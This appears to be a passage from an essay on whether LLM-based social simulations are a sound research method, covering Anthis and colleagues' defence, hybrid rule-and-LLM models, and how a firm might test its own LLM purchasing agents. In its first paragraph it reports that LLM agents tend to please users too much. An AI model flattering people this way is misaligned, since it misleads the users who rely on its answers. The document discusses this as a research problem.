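In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend the approach and consider its five main problems tractable: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user too much, reasoning unlike that of humans, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They suggest remedies such as training on data from social science experiments or adding long interviews with real people to the prompts. In one study they cite, agents built from interviews with 1,052 people predicted those people's survey answers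 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. For now, they recommend LLM simulations mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than a false alarm.

This evidence only partly addresses the critics' concerns because it mostly covers individuals who answer questions alone. Larooij and Törnberg excluded such studies and reviewed only interacting agents. An agent that predicts one person's survey answers well could still make small errors that grow when a hundred agents respond to one another.

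Hybrid models, in which an LLM makes some decisions and explicit rules handle the rest, may offer a practical compromise. A researcher can test each decision given to the LLM against the rule it replaced, as the Schelling team did. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, recommend adding LLMs to established modelling platforms such as NetLogo. They see LLM agents as most useful in interactive simulations and training games, and more problematic in models meant to explain or predict. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how much behaviour to delegate to LLMs as a central design question, and the question has no general answer.

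### When the LLM agent is itself the subject

Both sides of the dispute are mainly concerned with LLMs as substitutes for people. Larooij and Törnberg included only simulations meant to represent human behaviour, and Anthis and colleagues treat research into LLMs themselves as a separate field. Several of the objections no longer apply if a firm wants to know how its own LLM purchasing agents will behave. A hundred copies of one model may vary less than a hundred people, but the firm will be running a hundred copies. The agents' reasoning doesn't have to resemble human reasoning, and a conversation doesn't have to represent a year if the simulated agents act as often as the deployed ones.

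The objections to single runs and untested wordings still fully apply. Like a regulator testing a pricing agent, the firm should test the exact set-up it plans to use and retest it after every change. The firm also still needs evidence about the process that produced the result.

A language model agent may contribute in a public goods game because it recognises the game from its training data. It may well do the same in use whenever it recognises the game, but it might not recognise the same payoffs in a dispute over a shared software bill. The test should therefore include the documents and messages that the agent will receive in use.

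The test's realism also now depends on the agents' surroundings rather than on the agents themselves. The firm can test the real purchasing agent, but it still has to simulate the suppliers. If real suppliers bluff and simulated ones don't, the agent could do far better in the test than it would with real suppliers.
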